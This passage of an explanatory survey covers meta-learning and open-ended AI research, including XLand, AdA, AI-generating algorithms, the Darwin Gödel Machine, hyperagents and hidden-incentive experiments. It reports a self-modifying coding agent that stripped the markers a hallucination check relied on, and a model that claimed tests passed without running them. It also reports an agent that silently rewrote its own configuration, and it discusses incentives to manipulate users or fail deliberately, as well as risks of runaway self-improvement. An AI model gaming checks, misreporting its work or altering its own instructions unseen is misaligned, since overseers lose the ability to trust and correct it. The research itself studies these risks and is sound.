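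Stooke and colleagues suggest that this is a general fallback for situations the agent does not know how to handle. This useful behaviour requires the agent to recognize success without seeing its reward. Their analysis suggests that it can, since they could tell from the network's activations whether the agent was in a rewarding state with at least 80% accuracy. However, the designers had helped it learn this by training part of the network to predict whether the predicates in the agent's goal were true.

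The cube episode is much weaker evidence that the agent learns from its mistakes. An agent that moved objects at random until it recognized success would behave much the same. The early generations had also earned reward for changing things repeatedly, and the later ones may have inherited the habit through distillation. A better test would be to give the agent the same puzzle again and see whether it finished faster.

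In another episode that looks more like planning, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and walked up it. This fits a lucky discovery better than a plan to build a ramp, because the agent's estimate of its future reward rose sharply only after it had frozen the slab and the pyramid had come into view. Stooke and colleagues say that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp or simply moving objects around because it did not know what to do.

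The agent never succeeded at tasks that required several ramps. When there was a chasm between it and its target, it fell in and could not get out. No training world contained a place with no way out, so it had never needed to avoid getting trapped. When a co-player was following it, the agent also failed to lead the co-player to a particular floor, because it did not experiment with how the co-player would react. It learned to do this after the extra 30 minutes of training on an easier version of the task.

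When Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal halfway through an episode, which had never happened during training, the agent had almost no difficulty. On 500 simple tasks, it did about as well as when they also reset its memory at the change.

### The disagreement over how general the agent was

DeepMind (2021) called the work its "first steps" towards an agent that could play many different games without human data. It said its long-term aim was to create agents that react to completely new conditions.

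*How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, explained the training to safety researchers. One commenter there warned, without faulting the paper, that readers could easily overestimate the result by thinking the agent receives its goals in language. In the commenter's view, the agent does receive goals, but its modules are tied to them more directly than a language user's mind is to words.

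The agent's design supports this warning. Its network contains a module built for goals in XLand's format. The module estimates the expected reward from each option in a goal separately and directs attention to the most promising one, so the agent did not have to learn for itself that "or" means it can choose. Replacing the module with a simpler design lowered the 10th percentile by about 30%.

However, the agent had to apply this format to many games it had never played, and it usually did so competently, judging by its test scores. It seems fair to call it general within XLand, but the results give little reason to expect it to cope with different controls, different physics or goals that XLand's predicates cannot express.

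### How AdA learns hidden rules

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation directly by adding rules to XLand that transform objects. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. Some or all of a rule can be hidden from the agent. If its goal is to hold a purple cube and there isn't one, it has to find out which objects to combine, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs.

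AdA gets one to six attempts at each task during training, and each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each attempt, but AdA keeps its memory, as in RL². Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input, so it can use the reward to find out which actions worked.

The agent's memory is a Transformer-XL, a kind of transformer that stores earlier activations so that it can use information from further back. In the main experiments, this memory covered about 1,800 steps, enough for six maximum-length attempts.

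Bauer and colleagues tried two ways of choosing tasks: a filter like the one from 2021, with a control policy that did nothing, and prioritized level replay. For replay, they scored each task only on the agent's last attempt. The agent should have done most of its exploring by then, so the score probably counts less necessary exploration as regret. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned from a smaller agent they had already trained.

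The main single-player agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play at normal speed.

AdA was tested on 1,000 new tasks of the same kind with its weights fixed, and giving it more attempts improved its final score in over 80% of cases. The 2021 case studies lacked this evidence of an inner loop. Learning to use several attempts sometimes made LaMer worse on its first attempt, but AdA did as well on its first attempt as an agent trained only on single attempts.

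In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA tried different combinations of objects in its early attempts and sometimes reached a dead end. After finding the right combination, it collected those objects more directly in later attempts. When AdA had eight attempts, its score on the last one was close to that of a version trained further on such tasks. Bauer and colleagues call this behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration". It shows that AdA stores and uses what it has found, but not that it represents hypotheses explicitly.

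AdA could also learn from demonstrations, although its training included none. When a more skilled agent controlled AdA's character during the first attempt, AdA did better in all later attempts than it did without the demonstration, but it did not match the demonstrator.

### The comparison with human players

Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks kept out of training. Both improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the human players, especially in the early attempts.

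The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Bauer and colleagues also scaled each group's results by its own best score to allow for such systematic differences. This makes the rates of improvement easier to compare but removes information about which group played better.

People could solve a task that required using one object to move another, but AdA could not. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. People failed another task that AdA could solve, even though all the rules were visible, probably because it required skilled control of the character.

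The comparison supports the claim that AdA adapts to these tasks in about as many attempts as people need, but it does not show that AdA learns as efficiently as people across tasks in general. AdA had trained entirely on XLand's objects and kinds of rule, whereas the human players brought knowledge from elsewhere. The tool task suggests that AdA's advantage disappears when a task falls outside its training experience.

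### What AdA's adaptation depended on

AdA's results suggest that the three conditions in Botvinick's account (memory, reinforcement learning and a sequence of similar tasks) are not always enough in practice. Bauer and colleagues trained a version of AdA that met all three but used an ordinary recurrent network, and concluded that it could not adapt in this environment. Adding attention over past activations recovered most of the transformer's performance.

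The choice of tasks also had a large effect. Agents trained on uniformly sampled tasks did much worse, both on the first attempt and after several. Prioritized level replay did better than the filter, mainly when the agent had many attempts. Bauer and colleagues used one random seed for each of these comparisons because they had seen little variation between seeds.

Larger models adapted better, but only when they began by learning from a teacher, a method called distillation. Without a teacher, an agent whose transformer had 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million. When both began by learning from a teacher with 23 million parameters, the larger one did clearly better. Distillation helped even when teacher and student were the same size and the comparison counted the teacher's training. Bauer and colleagues suspect that it prevents the student from forming poor internal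 representations early on.

"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" also reports results for transformers with 6 million to 265 million parameters, all trained with the same teacher. Performance rose with model size, roughly following a power law, and the gain was larger when the agent had more attempts. But the largest model was only about 44 times the size of the smallest, and it was not always the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

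Scores also kept improving as the memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though a full episode of five attempts takes at most 1,500. Bauer and colleagues think this is because the network can use stored activations more easily than it can recover the same information indirectly.

Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on 200 million, especially on the tasks where they were weaker. The larger model gained more from the larger pool, which suggests that a large model can overfit even to 200 million tasks. Increasing the model's size also helped less when the training tasks were simple.

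AdA's training limited how long its inner loop could keep improving. Agents trained on up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13. When Bauer and colleagues raised the training maximum to 24 attempts and lengthened the memory, the agents could keep adapting for over 30 minutes. Lengthening the memory alone did not help.

These results suggest that a reinforcement learning agent is less likely to become a broad in-context learner by accident in an environment like XLand, where rewards are sparse. They are weaker evidence about agents that start from a pretrained language model, which already uses attention and has been trained on many kinds of text.

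### Later work up to 2026

Hoppmann and Scholz treat AdA as the latest step from small, specialized meta-learners to large generalist agents that learn to learn without being specially designed to. AdA is a poor example of such an agent, because its designers gave it repeated attempts, its own past rewards and a curriculum that selected for adaptation.

They also describe AdA as a transformer version of VariBAD, an earlier method that builds an explicit estimate of which task the agent is facing. Bauer and colleagues instead place AdA in the same family as RL², where the network has to develop any such estimate by itself. The difference matters for control because developers could inspect an explicit estimate directly, but would first have to find an implicit one among the network's activations.

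Hoppmann and Scholz conclude that generalist agents will not replace specialized meta-learners everywhere. Small devices cannot run such large models, and many applications involve only a narrow range of tasks. They also find that the main methods are hard to compare because researchers use such different benchmarks and measures. They are also concerned that companies increasingly train large models on private data, which makes outside scrutiny harder.

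Open environments solve part of this problem. XLand-MiniGrid moves XLand's system of goals and rules to a simple grid world, and Kinetix generates physics tasks in two dimensions. Because these environments need much less computation than a 3D world, outside researchers can use them to test claims about task selection, as Rutherford and colleagues did with XLand-MiniGrid. But a result in a grid world may not hold for an agent that works from images.

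Google DeepMind has also moved towards agents built on language models. According to *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent can navigate and solve problems in several 3D virtual worlds. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at NYU, called the result interesting and said that earlier attempts to train one system to play multiple games had not succeeded. His remark about earlier attempts seems to conflict with DeepMind's claims for XLand, but XLand's games all share one set of controls and one physics engine, so they could also count as a single game with many goals.

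SIMA 2's performance is harder to explain than that of the XLand agents. Bauer and colleagues knew every kind of task that AdA had trained on, so they could trace its failure with tools to a gap in its training. SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, so its success in a new game could come from training in other games or from something Gemini had already learned from text.

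## Leaving the architecture, the learning rule and the tasks all to search

People designed AdA's network, its outer-loop algorithm and the physics of its world. DiscoRL searched for a learning rule, but in games that people had made. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argued for leaving the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments all to search. He calls such a process an AI-generating algorithm. It would produce general AI, which he loosely defines as AI at least as smart as humans.

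### Clune's case

Clune, one of POET's designers, contrasts this route with what he calls the manual approach. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, such as attention, value functions and optimizers like Adam, and later combine them into one machine. Clune lists dozens of candidate blocks and notes that the most ambitious combinations so far had used about six to thirteen. A block may work well with some others and badly with the rest, and he thinks combining them all could take a team the size of the Apollo program.

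An AI-generating algorithm would learn the blocks instead. It rests on what Clune calls three pillars:

1. Search for the network's architecture.
2. Meta-learn the learning algorithm, as RL² does.
3. Generate the training environments, including the rewards that define success in them.

Clune considered the third pillar the hardest and knew of no attempt to combine all three. To generate environments, he preferred a process with no final target, which keeps an environment if agents can still learn something there and if experience from earlier environments helps them learn it faster. He rejected the obvious alternative of keeping environments that make agents score higher on an intelligence test. He cited an example from the researchers Stanley and Lehman, who imagined selecting bacteria by IQ. Every bacterium would score zero, so the test would give the search no direction.

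Clune supports the proposal with the history of machine learning, the example of evolution, and a guess that this route needs fewer building blocks.

### Do learned parts keep replacing hand-made ones?

Clune's clearest historical example of learned parts replacing hand-designed ones is computer vision. Programmers first wrote whole vision systems by hand. Later they wrote only the detectors for features such as edges, and trained a learning algorithm to use them. From about 2012, networks learned the features too, and performed better. Clune expected the same to happen to the machinery of learning itself, and pointed out that an automatically discovered architecture held the record on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark.

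Later results are mixed. DiscoRL's rule did better on Atari than the hand-written rules, as Clune would have predicted. But Celo2 became reliable only after its designers reduced the role of the learned part, and the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, was designed by people. Learned components may still replace hand-designed ones in the long run, but the trend can't tell us when any particular component will be replaced.

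The claim about fewer building blocks is harder to check. Clune presents it as a hypothesis and accepts that researchers would still have to supply some blocks, such as kinds of neuron or a way to maintain separate populations. A short list of blocks could also take longer to find than a long one if each block is harder to identify.

### What evolution proves

Clune argues that his route is the only one known to be capable of producing general intelligence, because Darwinian evolution, a simple process, produced the human mind. He says evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", without giving a figure, and the goal is to do the same "without requiring a planet-sized computer". He predicts that researchers will save several orders of magnitude of computation by copying only the features of evolution that mattered.

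Nobody yet knows which features those are, so the size of the saving is unknown. For comparison, finding VeLO's single update rule took 4,000 TPU-months of outer training, and an update rule is only part of the second pillar.

A selection effect weakens the argument further. Whether evolution produces human-level intelligence on one in ten planets with simple life or on only one in a trillion, anyone who asks how likely it is lives on a planet where it happened. Earth's history therefore shows that evolution can produce human-level intelligence, but is very little evidence of how often it does. If one in a trillion is right, even a perfect simulation of the early Earth would almost certainly fail, and it would take about a trillion such simulations, on average, to get one success. Clune also treats the likelihood as unknown, listing it among the things we could learn from AI-generating algorithms.

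### Whether language models count for or against the forecast

Clune thought AI-generating algorithms were more likely than the manual approach to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. His main reason was that simple methods that can make use of more computation tend to outperform others over time. He also expected the manual approach to produce better systems in the near to middle term, and acknowledged that it had an advantage while computation was scarce.

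Large language models didn't come from Clune's route. People chose their architecture and training objective, and the training data came mostly from human writing instead of generated environments. This is only weak evidence against Clune's forecast, because he expected hand-designed systems to lead at first.

In other ways language models resemble what Clune had in mind. They use a few components at very large scale, and they learn from examples in their context although nobody wrote an algorithm for that. He wrote that if a few basic principles turned out to be enough, the manual approach would have become more like his own, which would validate his. That makes the forecast hard to refute, because he could count a success of the manual approach as a success for his own. Language models support the claim that learning from a few ingredients works better than assembling many, but they give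 little support to the claim that those ingredients must include generated environments and a search for the architecture.

Clune's later work makes more use of human data. In 2019 he described an algorithm that starts from scratch, and mentioned access to the Internet as one way to speed it up. By 2022 he was writing about "standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets", a line that Hughes and colleagues quote. The self-rewriting agents he has worked on since all start from a pretrained language model.

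### The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reach a similar position from their definition of open-endedness by novelty and learnability. To state it formally, let ℓ(t, T) be an observer's expected error in predicting a system's product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later product T′ with

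ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).

It is learnable if seeing more products always helps, so that for t < t′ < T,

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A television showing random static fails the first condition, because the observer soon learns the statistics of static and nothing gets harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of static fails the second, because the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one. The Go program AlphaGo meets both conditions while it trains, because its successive versions play moves that experts do not expect, and people who study those moves play better against it.

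Hughes and colleagues then argue that a superhuman AI must be capable of open-ended discovery, because it would by definition outperform every human at a wide range of tasks, and human knowledge grows through such discovery. In their view, a model trained on a fixed dataset is not capable of it, because an observer who had learned the dataset would eventually stop being surprised by the model. A dataset could in principle teach the skill of discovery, but people rarely record how they made their discoveries, including the failures. They conclude that the fastest path to such an AI is to combine language models, which carry human ideas of what is interesting, with an algorithm that keeps generating and testing new things.

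One weakness is that the example concerns AlphaGo's training, not the finished program. If DeepMind had stopped training and frozen the weights, AlphaGo would have remained superhuman at Go without producing any new versions. The example therefore suggests, at most, that an open-ended process is needed to make such a system. Clune's paper also contains a counterexample to any strict link between open-endedness and general intelligence. An AI-generating algorithm could aim to pass the Turing test and halt once it succeeded, and an endless source of new music would be open-ended without ever becoming generally intelligent.

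Whether the step about fixed datasets holds depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues accept that a model trained on a broad enough dataset can look open-ended to people, because people forget what they have read. They also accept that a model might recombine ideas in its context if something outside the model checked the results. They expected gains from scaling on passively collected data to level off soon. Later progress is not a clean test of that prediction, because developers have added reinforcement learning and tools to the same models.

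Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept the definition and draw a warning from it. If a system's later products always become harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, then a safety test run today covers less and less of what the system will do. They want the risks dealt with before further development. Their conclusion needs an extra premise, because surprising products need not be harmful. They acknowledge this for alignment, saying that the failure they describe does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Hughes and colleagues regard human understanding as part of the goal, since a system is no longer open-ended for people who can't learn from its products, but defining open-endedness this way does not ensure that a system stays understandable.

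### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps. Clune is one of the paper's two senior authors.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and a body of Python code that determines which tools the model has and how it works through a problem. The loop is:

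1. Start an archive with one simple agent, which can run shell commands and view or overwrite files.
2. Pick a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
3. Examine the parent's failures on a coding benchmark and propose one new feature.
4. Have the parent add this feature to a copy of its own code.
5. Test the new agent, first on 10 coding tasks and then on more if it does well enough.
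6. Keep the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Return to step 2.

Agents that are better at coding should also be better at step 4, so progress on the benchmark can speed up later progress. Like POET's population, the archive is meant to preserve stepping stones. At two points in one run, ancestors of the eventual winner scored below their own parents, so a method that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

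After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks tested from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The loop had produced agents that edited files in better ways, made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best one.

The winner scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The search scores may be inflated, because picking the best of many noisy scores tends to favor lucky ones. Zhang and colleagues' transfer tests are better evidence. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never encountered, twice the first agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the first agent's 20.0%. The improvements also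 held when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude model used in the search. With the newer model, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the first agent solved 19.0%.

Two further runs each removed part of the design, and both did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made every modification, and progress soon levelled off. The other kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, so one bad change could hold back everything after it.

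People still do much of the design work in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). They wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents, chose the benchmarks, and supplied the language model. In Clune's terms, the DGM searches over something like an architecture, the code around the model, but does not search over the learning rule or the tasks. A run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks.

### How one agent beat its test

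Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM on the problem of imaginary tool calls. With a long history in its context, the Claude model sometimes wrote out a tool call it had not made, along with a made-up result. In one log it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

To measure this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to 1 point per task for avoiding this, and up to 1 more for using tools properly throughout. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

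One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did this by removing the markers from the log, so the check could not detect the tool calls that the model was still inventing.

This does not show that the agent meant to cheat. The comments in its code describe the edit as a switch to a more structured log format, and it might have been ordinary tidying that happened to disable the check. The loop would have given it the top score either way. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of gaming happened more often when agents could see the checking code, so hiding the code reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it.

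The researchers could identify the cause because the DGM stores every version of the code with its ancestry. An RL² network leaves no such record of how its learning procedure changed. The record helps only with inspecting the code, since the language model inside each agent is no easier to inspect than any other.

### The successors of 2026

In the DGM, a fixed procedure turns an agent's failures into an instruction for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. Making the procedure editable matters outside coding because getting better at a task like reviewing papers does not make an agent better at editing its own code.

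The table gives median test scores over five runs. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In reward design, it writes a reward function for a simulated four-legged robot, and the score depends on what the robot learns from it.

| System | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
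| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The first agent scored zero in paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format. Hyperagents clearly beat the original DGM, but their lead over the DGM version adapted by hand was not statistically significant. Search therefore matched the human designers at this job but did not clearly surpass them. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's.

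The changes to the meta agents' code also amounted to meta-learning, since they added methods that were useful on other tasks, such as keeping a memory of past attempts and tracking performance. When the researchers moved hyperagents from paper review and robotics to grading mathematical proofs, the hyperagents produced much better graders within 50 rounds, whereas the original meta agent produced almost no improvement.

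The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other descendants, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which uses an agent to evolve learned optimizers, calls the newest systems, including hyperagents, "fully open-ended". Zhang and colleagues claim less for hyperagents. Their main experiments used a frozen language model, fixed tasks and a fixed rule for choosing parents, and they write that the results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

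Companies are investigating self-rewriting agents. Meta contributed to *Hyperagents*, and researchers at Sakana AI helped to build the DGM. Both papers present self-improvement as a way to speed up science, but neither describes a company building its main models this way.

### AI in the laboratories' own research

AI companies also use their models for ordinary AI research, where people still direct much of the work. According to Anthropic's September 2026 index, its model Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development. But the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on that model, finds no sustained twofold acceleration.

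The two findings are compatible. Suppose that the 26% is a share of the time the work used to take, and that Claude now does this share instantly while the other 74% takes as long as before. The whole would then finish only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably speeds up some of the other work too, but doing a large share of the tasks does not by itself imply a large speedup. Both figures are also a company's assessment of its own product.

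### Clune's warning about a sudden step

Clune considered his own route more dangerous than the manual one. An AI-generating algorithm is meant to start a runaway process, and he thought the process could start without warning. An amount of computation that had never produced much of interest might be enough once somebody added the last missing ingredient. The scientist "may not know they have finally stumbled upon the key ingredients until afterwards". He thought this was unlikely soon and expected to see signs of progress first.

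He also expects developers to understand such an AI less and to have less control over its values, especially if its training rewards ruthless competition. Evolution caused enormous suffering in animals on the way to human intelligence, and he worries that an algorithm that copied it might make its agents suffer too. Clune published the idea anyway, because he thought that people would pursue the fastest route to general AI whether or not he described it, and that society should have time to prepare.

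The published experiments have shown nothing like a runaway process. The DGM improved over two weeks at a rate that people could follow, and its frozen language model limited its progress. But the SWE-bench run bears on the warning, because a large group of later improvements descended from one modest change, a tool that replaces an exact piece of text in a file. Zhang and colleagues could recognize the tool's importance from the family tree once it had descendants, but someone watching only the top score would have had little reason to single it out when it appeared.

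A change can also go unnoticed in a system already in use. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that runs on a language model. The agent had scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and its user noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later.

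## Deciding where the objective sits and what it rewards

The OpenClaw agent could change its own instructions because they were in a file it could edit. Other trained learners have their objective in a reward signal, a description of the goal, or weights that stay fixed after training. The objective's location affects who can redirect the system later and whether cutting off the reward would change anything.

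| Design | Where the objective is | Who can change it after training | Likely effect of removing or altering the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | In the reward that the network receives at every step | Anyone who controls that input | The network loses its evidence about which actions pay, or learns the wrong ones |
| XLand agent (2021) | In the goal that the agent receives with each image | Anyone who writes the goal, within XLand's format | None, because the agent never receives its reward |
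| VeLO | In VeLO's weights, which outer training selected for low final training loss | The user picks the loss for each new network, but not how VeLO responds to it | A different loss changes the gradients, so the new network learns something else |
| DiscoRL | In the update rule, which the outer loop selected for the agents' return | The user picks the reward in a new environment, but the rule sets the agent's targets | Depends on how the rule uses the reward |
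| Task generators (POET, PAIRED, OMNI) | In the test for choosing tasks, such as difficulty, novelty, regret or interestingness | Developers, but only by training the agent further | None on a finished agent, though further training would go differently |
| Populations that evolve by survival or replication | In the conditions that decide which agents get copied | Developers, but only for later generations | There may be no reward to remove |

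### Removing or changing the reward

Wang and colleagues' bandit network performed at chance level without the reward as an input. A false reward could do more harm than a missing one. If someone reversed the reward input of a network trained to play optimally on bandits whose arms pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the network would receive 0 for every payout and 1 for every failure. The good arm would then appear to pay 10% of the time and the bad arm 90%. This looks exactly like an ordinary bandit from training, so the network would settle on the bad arm and could not detect the change. Anyone with access to the reward input, including the developer, can therefore redirect such a network without retraining it.

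The 2021 XLand agent is easier to redirect safely, because its goal is a statement that people can read. It coped well when Stooke and colleagues replaced its goal halfway through an episode. But a written goal doesn't specify how to reach it. In a task called Stop Rolling, the agent earned reward while a sphere was neither touching the floor at the bottom of a slope nor in the agent's hands. Stooke and colleagues report that the fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, earning reward during each fall. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body. Both behaviours satisfied the written goal, but the second is much closer to what the task's name suggests.

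A learned update rule can train agents without a reward once the rule itself has been trained. In *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), an outer loop trains a loss function, which then trains new agents from scratch. The outer loop selects loss functions by the final return of the agents they train. At the start of outer training, the agents learn mostly from a standard loss that uses the reward, but its weight gradually falls to zero. The learned loss receives the agent's observations and actions but usually not its reward. If the reward changed in a new environment, this loss would still train agents towards the old objective.

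The exception was a group of tasks in which a simulated robot had to move sometimes forwards and sometimes backwards. The robot's observations didn't indicate the right direction, so the researchers added the reward to the loss function's inputs. A learned rule can work without the reward only if its other inputs are enough to identify the objective.

*NoRML* (2019) adapts a policy to a new environment without a reward. It learns an advantage function, which estimates how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, and uses that estimate in place of the reward. The policy could adapt to changed dynamics or drifting sensors after a single trial. This is useful for a robot that nobody can score outside the laboratory, but it also means that an operator could not stop or redirect the learning by cutting off the reward.

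### Rewards in a language model's context

A reward in the input does not necessarily act as an objective. Language-model agents often receive a log of their earlier attempts with a score for each, and they tend to improve as the log grows. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the scores contributed to this improvement. They had a 9-billion-parameter model attempt each coding problem 50 times and each task in a text-based science game 10 times. The log contained the true scores in some runs and reversed scores, random scores or no scores in others.

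The model did better with every version of the log than with no log. Reversed scores reduced its performance slightly on the coding problems, while random or missing scores made almost no difference.

Kwon and colleagues then gave six models a fixed set of five earlier attempts at each coding problem and changed only the scores. The attempts with true scores helped in 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem, but true scores worked better than both reversed and random ones in only 14 of those. This count probably understates the effect of rewards, because they counted ties as insensitivity to reward, and ties are likely when the score is the fraction of unit tests passed.

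A more direct measurement gave a similar result. Showing one model ten earlier attempts raised the share of its answers that repeated one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. Adding scores made it more likely to repeat the best attempt and less likely to repeat the worst, as reinforcement learning would. But the largest effect of a score was only about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt at all. With true scores, 30.5% of answers repeated an earlier attempt, and labelling every attempt a failure lowered this only to about 27%. The model seems to have learned mainly by imitating the attempts it was shown.

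*Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports the opposite for a similar method. Performance dropped without the reward, and asking the model to try something different without giving it scores worked significantly worse. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement, since this comparison used the best result so far, while Kwon and colleagues averaged the results of each attempt. The papers also used different tasks.

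Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models or models trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) gives some evidence about the second group. In a trained transformer's internal map of the environment, the rewarded location was sometimes farther from the others, and setting the reward to zero changed the map. Reward therefore affects what such a network represents, but the result does not show how much the network's performance depends on reward.

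A developer can steer an RL² network through the scores it receives, because its outer loop trained it to act on the reward. For an ordinary language model, Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that removing bad attempts from the log would work better than giving them low scores.

### The generator's objective and the agent's objective

Open-ended systems have at least two objectives. In PAIRED, for example, the main agent earns reward for reaching the goal, and the generator earns reward for building mazes with high regret. Neither objective measures what the designers usually want from the whole system, which is an agent with broad and useful skills. Both the agent and the generator could score well on an endless supply of mazes without the agent learning anything useful elsewhere.

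XLand's designers came closer to their real aim by also comparing agents on a separate set of validation tasks. They compared agents in the first two generations by the share of tasks in which they earned any reward, and agents in later generations by the percentile scores. This favors broad competence, though only on the kinds of game that XLand can generate.

Clune said he did not know what the reward for an environment generator should be, and he suggested learning progress and useful earlier experience only as criteria to try. He listed keeping the generated environments relevant to the real world as a separate open question. A generator could meet his criteria and still produce an intelligence that is alien to people.

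The two objectives can also interact. Because XLand's filter drops tasks on which the agent does no better than a random policy, the agent could get easier training tasks by deliberately failing at the hard ones. Whether it would learn to do this depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this dependence on the algorithm. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or, against its designers' wishes, by changing its users so that they become easier to predict.

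Krueger and colleagues use three terms for such incentives:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the score.
- It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would adopt the behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

If some users are easier to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive away those who are hard to predict. An algorithm that learns from each prediction separately hides this incentive, because it never connects a recommendation with later changes in the audience. An outer loop that compares recommenders after many predictions can reveal it. Even then, the recommender may not act on the incentive if working out who would leave is too hard.

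A learner's failure to show a behaviour is weak evidence that the incentive for it is hidden, since the learner may lack the ability or the training. Krueger and colleagues addressed this by building tests so simple that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### The prediction test

In one of these tests, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both have a mean of 0, so predicting 0 for each gives the lowest expected squared error at that step. The second number has a variance of 1, and the first normally has a variance of σ². But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is 0 at the next step.

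Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected error now and removes σ² from the error at the next step, so it lowers the total expected error over time when σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has an expected error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step, while one that keeps predicting just above 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25. If σ² is 0.1, always predicting 0 is better, with an error of 1.1 compared with about 1.25.

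The designers want honest predictions of 0, so a learner fails the test if it predicts above 0.5. Ordinary gradient descent almost always passed. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, regardless of the next step, and this pulls the second prediction back towards 0.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, the method XLand used to manage its populations of agents. At regular intervals, it replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and made small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, although the loss function had not changed. Some learners happen to predict above 0.5, score better as a result and get copied, so the outer loop selects for the manipulative prediction even though gradient descent works against it.

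### A second test, against the learner's past self

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should consider only the current round and defect. Cooperation therefore counts as failure, because it shows that training has revealed an incentive to influence the future.

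The basic algorithm again passed almost every time, but population-based training often failed. Failures were more common in larger populations, where unusual learners are more likely to appear, and with shorter intervals, which let the outer loop select more often.

Failures occurred even when the outer loop acted after every round and so could not add up future rewards. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is likely to be earning 0 while habitual defectors earn −0.5. Because of this correlation, selecting the agents with the best current scores favors cooperators.

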